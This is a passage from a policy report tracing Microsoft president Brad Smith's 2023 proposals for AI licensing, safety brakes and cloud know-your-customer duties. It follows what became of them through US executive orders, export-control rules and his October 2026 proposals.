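Dally objected that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in the development of AI. Developers had published the algorithms, anyone could carry a trained model away on a portable drive, and firms in Asia and Europe also made suitable chips. He warned that strict American controls could drive buyers to chips from Singapore, for example. Programmers would then write their software for those chips, and the United States would lose the lead that gave it influence. The argument may be right even though Nvidia had a commercial interest in making it.

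It does little to weaken the case for safety brakes, because an electricity company cannot move its grid abroad and the regulator knows where to find it. It weakens the case for the know-your-customer duty more, because that duty binds only those who rent computing power from a provider that makes the checks. Someone with enough chips of their own, or an account with a less careful foreign provider, could avoid it.

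Egan and Heim nevertheless thought that governments could control rented computing more precisely than exported chips. A country cannot recall a chip after selling it, but a cloud provider can limit or suspend a customer's access at any time, and most of the providers were American. A thief could carry a large model on a portable drive but would still need powerful chips to run it, and might have to rent them. Portability is a greater problem with small models, which need little hardware.

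Shortly before Dally gave the Singapore example, Smith described to Blumenthal an export regime that would combine controls on chips, data centres and models. Officials might still let Nvidia export chips to a country they had doubts about, provided the chips went to a trusted, licensed data centre that kept the model secure, checked its customers and ruled out certain uses. Buyers would have reason to accept these terms as long as American technology was better than the alternatives.

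Smith conceded to Dally that the issue was complicated, but rejected the idea that a company may sell something because a competitor will if it doesn't. He said that protecting people's rights was "the best reason in the world to lose some business". That is a good reason for Microsoft to refuse a sale, but it does not address Dally's point that the buyer may get the technology elsewhere.

### How much would providers have to watch?

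Ossoff shared Hartzog's fear of unprecedented surveillance and also doubted that anyone could police portable models without international law. Smith replied that coordination was more likely to come from like-minded governments than from a global authority, at least at first, and he again used banks as a comparison. That comparison helps with rented computing, but not with Ossoff's example of a small model on a device that has gone offline.

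Smith had conceded in his written testimony that lawmakers would have to balance security against privacy and freedom of expression. He thought they could do so by regulating only the riskiest uses. The effect on privacy would depend largely on what providers had to record, and later proposals differ widely on this. Egan and Heim's scheme relies on customers' identities and on technical details that providers already hold for billing, and does not require access to code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recommends that providers keep only the information regulators need, under strong privacy protections. By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out a way to pause AI development worldwide, would have providers log all access and patterns of use under each user's identity. Under that plan, chips could also report large-scale use to the authorities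 automatically.

The narrower schemes are suited to finding out who was training the most powerful models, which is what Egan and Heim designed theirs to do. Smith also wanted KYC rules to help stop fraud and foreign influence campaigns. A propagandist needs very little computing power and can register under a plausible name, so identity checks and billing records might show nothing unusual. To catch that customer, a provider would have to examine what people were asking the model to do.

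## What became of the proposals, and does Microsoft still hold them?

By December 2026, none of Smith's main proposals had become general US federal law. No federal statute required licences for frontier models or safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure, and there was no known general requirement for cloud providers to identify their customers. Parts of the proposals reappeared in executive orders and export controls. In October 2026, Smith again called for safety rules, but press accounts of his new proposals do not mention licences or a new agency.

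### Biden's executive order and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, seven weeks after the hearing. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, roughly five times the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected them and the results of their safety tests. This gave the government the advance notice that Smith had listed first among his conditions for a licence. But the order gave officials no power to stop a release because of a test result.

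For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the limit was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. This partly solved Smith's "conundrum" about the small model that helps someone create a virus, because it covered smaller models in one dangerous field without covering every academic project. It would still not have covered a small model that learned biology from ordinary text.

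The order included narrower identity checks than Smith had proposed. It required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would require providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. American customers were exempt, so an American propagandist or fraudster could have rented computing power without an identity check.

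The order set out steps for making voluntary safety guidelines for critical infrastructure compulsory. The Department of Homeland Security published the guidelines in April 2024, but the government had not made them compulsory when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then, the Commerce Department had also not finished its cloud rule or a second rule that would have made the reports on training runs quarterly.

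The revocation ended the order's reporting scheme but left some of the groundwork for the other proposals in place. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which remained in force. The government's AI testing body survived too, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It works with developers by agreement, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) includes it among the company's partners.

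### Congress

The Senate working group's May 2024 roadmap, which drew on the Insight Forums, proposed neither a licensing regime nor a new AI regulator. It encouraged committees to work out when the law should require a model to be evaluated before release, a question Smith had wanted Congress to settle.

Blumenthal and Hawley do not appear to have turned their whole framework into a bill. In September 2025 they introduced a narrower one, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would run a programme to test the most advanced systems. A developer that released such a system without taking part would face a fine of $1 million a day. Like a licensing law, the bill made release depend on a government programme, but it required developers only to take part and hand over information, and it set no standard that a model had to meet.

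Blumenthal had hoped for a law by the end of 2023, but there is no sign that the proposal was enacted. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In November, after the Democrats won a majority, the technology policy coalition Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

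### Voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

In May 2026, Trump declined to sign a first version of an order on advanced AI, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, PBS reported. The order he signed in June set up a voluntary scheme. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it. The order also stated that the scheme should not be read as authorising compulsory licences or preclearance, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont objected that a voluntary order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", as King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* records.

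The same month, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to give early access to its GPT-5.6 models only to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions had eased by early July, but the government had published no standard for either decision and no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* that critics thought this looked like a licensing regime without a law behind it.

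Smith agreed with much of that criticism. "What we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules," he told Nolan, adding that businesses could not plan without rules. He thought the government had been right to act on the information it had about Fable. By his account, officials first asked Anthropic to take the model off the market. When the company refused, they used export controls because they had no other tool.

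The episode supports one part of Smith's 2023 argument. A licensing law could have given officials a power designed for the purpose. It could also have provided Anthropic with published criteria and perhaps a right of appeal. But the Blueprint did not say what test result should lead to a refusal. Under a law with the same gap, officials would have had clearer authority, but developers would not have known much more about how to satisfy them.

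### Chip exports and "know your customer"

Export controls also produced the nearest thing to Smith's KYC duty. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and a new control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models. The control on weights addressed Smith's warning that moving them between countries was trivially easy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally withdrew most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

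In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access a condition for certain chip exports to China. The condition applied only to those exports, so it created no general duty for cloud providers.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau wanted to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting the chips in a third country, as it explained in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The new rule works as follows, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

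- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation chips can do at once. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
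- The duty also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the original export.
- Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or "face future export restrictions".

To comply, a data centre has to know who its customers are and who owns them, which is also the first step in Egan and Heim's scheme. Morrison Foerster therefore advised operators to review their customer checks.

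The two approaches diverge after that step. Smith wanted providers to look at what customers from any country did with sensitive AI, and to report suspicious training runs. The November rule depends on nationality, so a Chinese firm with a harmless purpose can trigger the licence requirement, while an American or French firm with a dangerous one does not. Its threshold is also much lower in practice than the one Egan and Heim proposed, since the supercomputer that trained GPT-4 had more than 10,000 processors, although of an older type.

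A Chinese company might also be able to get around the rule by renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, because the rule adds it up only within one data centre or a linked group. People once split bank deposits in much the same way to avoid triggering reports.

### What Microsoft said from 2023 to mid-2026

Smith argued for licences in his 2023 Senate testimony, and Microsoft also supported a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models in its submission to that year's AI safety summit in Britain, according to the summary in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. In February 2024 Smith suggested that the world's most powerful technology should have "at least as much regulation as a carton of milk", according to Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024).

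Smith's emphasis had changed by 8 May 2025, when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing on how to win the AI race against China. He talked mainly about electricity, skilled workers and exports, and argued that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Altman, who had asked for licences in 2023, told the same hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Smith did not go that far. When senators raised a ten-year pause on state AI laws, or some other way for federal law to override them, he said the details mattered, but he favoured federal leadership, particularly on product safety and reviews before release.

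Microsoft's position on state laws was less clear after that. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Days later, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, warned that opposition to regulation would hold the field back. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. A company can consistently prefer one federal licence to fifty state laws, but the ban was hard to reconcile with the Blueprint because it would have stopped states from regulating AI without putting any federal safety rules in place.

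In September 2025 California enacted a law requiring developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and Smith later requested something similar.

At a summit in India in February 2026, Smith said AI companies could act responsibly without waiting for legislation, for example on protecting children and on changes to people's jobs (Hersey, 2026). In 2023, by contrast, he had answered Hawley's questions about children by pointing to a licensing obligation. But saying that companies can act before a law exists is not the same as opposing one, and he was not talking about frontier models in 2026.

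Microsoft meanwhile adopted some of the Blueprint's ideas as company policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets internal rules for identifying "highly capable" models before the relevant risks emerge, and leaves less capable models to the company's ordinary procedures. Smith had proposed the same distinction for the law, but here Microsoft applies it instead of a regulator.

His July 2026 interview was closer to the Blueprint. He said frontier models needed assessment before release, and the government should not be "heavy-handed" but should have "enough of a touch that you can do what needs to be done". Later that month Microsoft joined Nvidia, Meta and more than 20 other technology companies in opposing broad restrictions on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). In 2023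 Smith had left the treatment of open models to Congress, so this filled a gap in Microsoft's position. The new position also made a strict licence harder to defend, since developers of open models would struggle to meet conditions on controlled release.

### The proposals of October 2026

Smith set out new proposals in a BBC interview released on 11 October 2026. He began with an emergency brake on any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. Both the companies that run the models and the cloud infrastructure underneath would have one. He also wanted a legal duty to write incident reports and to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems, as companies already do after a data breach. According to Constantin (2026), in *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft’s Brad Smith tells the BBC*, he thought the most important question was whether government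 evaluators should approve frontier models before release. He called voluntary pledges a good step but no longer enough.

Microsoft does not seem to have published a comparable paper. Its *Responsible AI* page, which lists the company's posts on the subject up to 27 October, includes none that sets out these proposals, though a text may exist elsewhere. The comparison below is therefore between a detailed policy paper and sworn testimony on one side and press reports of interviews on the other, so an item missing from the reports may still be company policy.

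| Proposal in 2023 | Position reported in October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before a frontier model's deployment | Sign-off by government evaluators before release | Changed in form, possibly the same in effect |
| New federal agency | No American agency named; Britain's AI Security Institute praised | Not mentioned |
| Safety brake on AI that controls critical infrastructure | The same, and also on AI that controls autonomous devices | Kept and widened |
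| Licensed data centres with a second brake | A brake in the cloud infrastructure | Brake kept, licence not mentioned |
| Know-your-customer duty | None | Not mentioned |
| Labels on AI-generated content | None | Not mentioned |
| Monitoring after release | Legal duty to report incidents and tell victims | Extended |

Whether Smith still wants licences depends on what he means by sign-off. If a developer may not release a model without it, sign-off is a licence to deploy, which matches his answer to Ossoff in 2023. He made the same comparison both times, to the certification of passenger aircraft. If evaluators only publish their findings and the developer decides, sign-off is much weaker than a licence. Smith's words to the BBC fit either reading, since he proposed only to learn from the inspection of other products and "think about how to apply it to AI".

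Smith wanted Britain to lead on the rules because he thought its AI Security Institute was the best in the world at testing models, and because officials in Washington view London differently from Brussels. That does not settle whether Microsoft still holds its 2023 proposals, because the institute gets access to models before release through voluntary agreements. The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns* reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said only that the government would consider regulating advanced models if that system proved insufficient. Copying the institute as it stands would give the United States expert evaluation but no power to refuse a model's release.

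### Why the emphasis moved

Microsoft is not known to have explained why Smith now talks about sign-off instead of licences, though it has given reasons for wanting rules. In October Smith said that AI was moving "faster than the speed of safety" and that this harmed both the public and the industry. Two days after the BBC released the interview, he told reporters in Dublin that companies obviously had to do more about safety, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently been involved in security incidents during testing, which also explains why incident reports were added to the list.

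Smith also gave a commercial reason. After the US government's action against Anthropic, politicians in Europe and Canada warned against depending on American technology. Smith told Nolan that foreign customers "will not buy what we have to sell" unless they are confident that supply will continue. Published rules would reduce the risk that a model Microsoft sells abroad suddenly becomes unavailable.

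Critics of the industry have offered less flattering explanations. In 2023 GeekWire pointed out that Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on the governance of new technology, resources few competitors could match under a licensing system. By October 2026 some companies were calling for AI development to slow down, and sceptics thought executives might want to preserve their firms' lead, head off a wider government backlash or cut their own spending, according to The Jerusalem Post. Smith's proposals did not include a slowdown, but the first two motives could also apply to safety rules.

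Barrett predicted that companies would lose their enthusiasm once Congress had specific bills to consider. This fits the reported lobbying of 2025 better than it fits Smith's statements in 2026, when he asked for more binding rules as the pressure to regulate grew. But general principles are easier to support than a bill, and Smith's October list did not commit Microsoft to any particular bill.

Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British institute that Smith has praised, now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic. Smith mentioned both roles when he interviewed Sunak on his podcast, Tools and Weapons.
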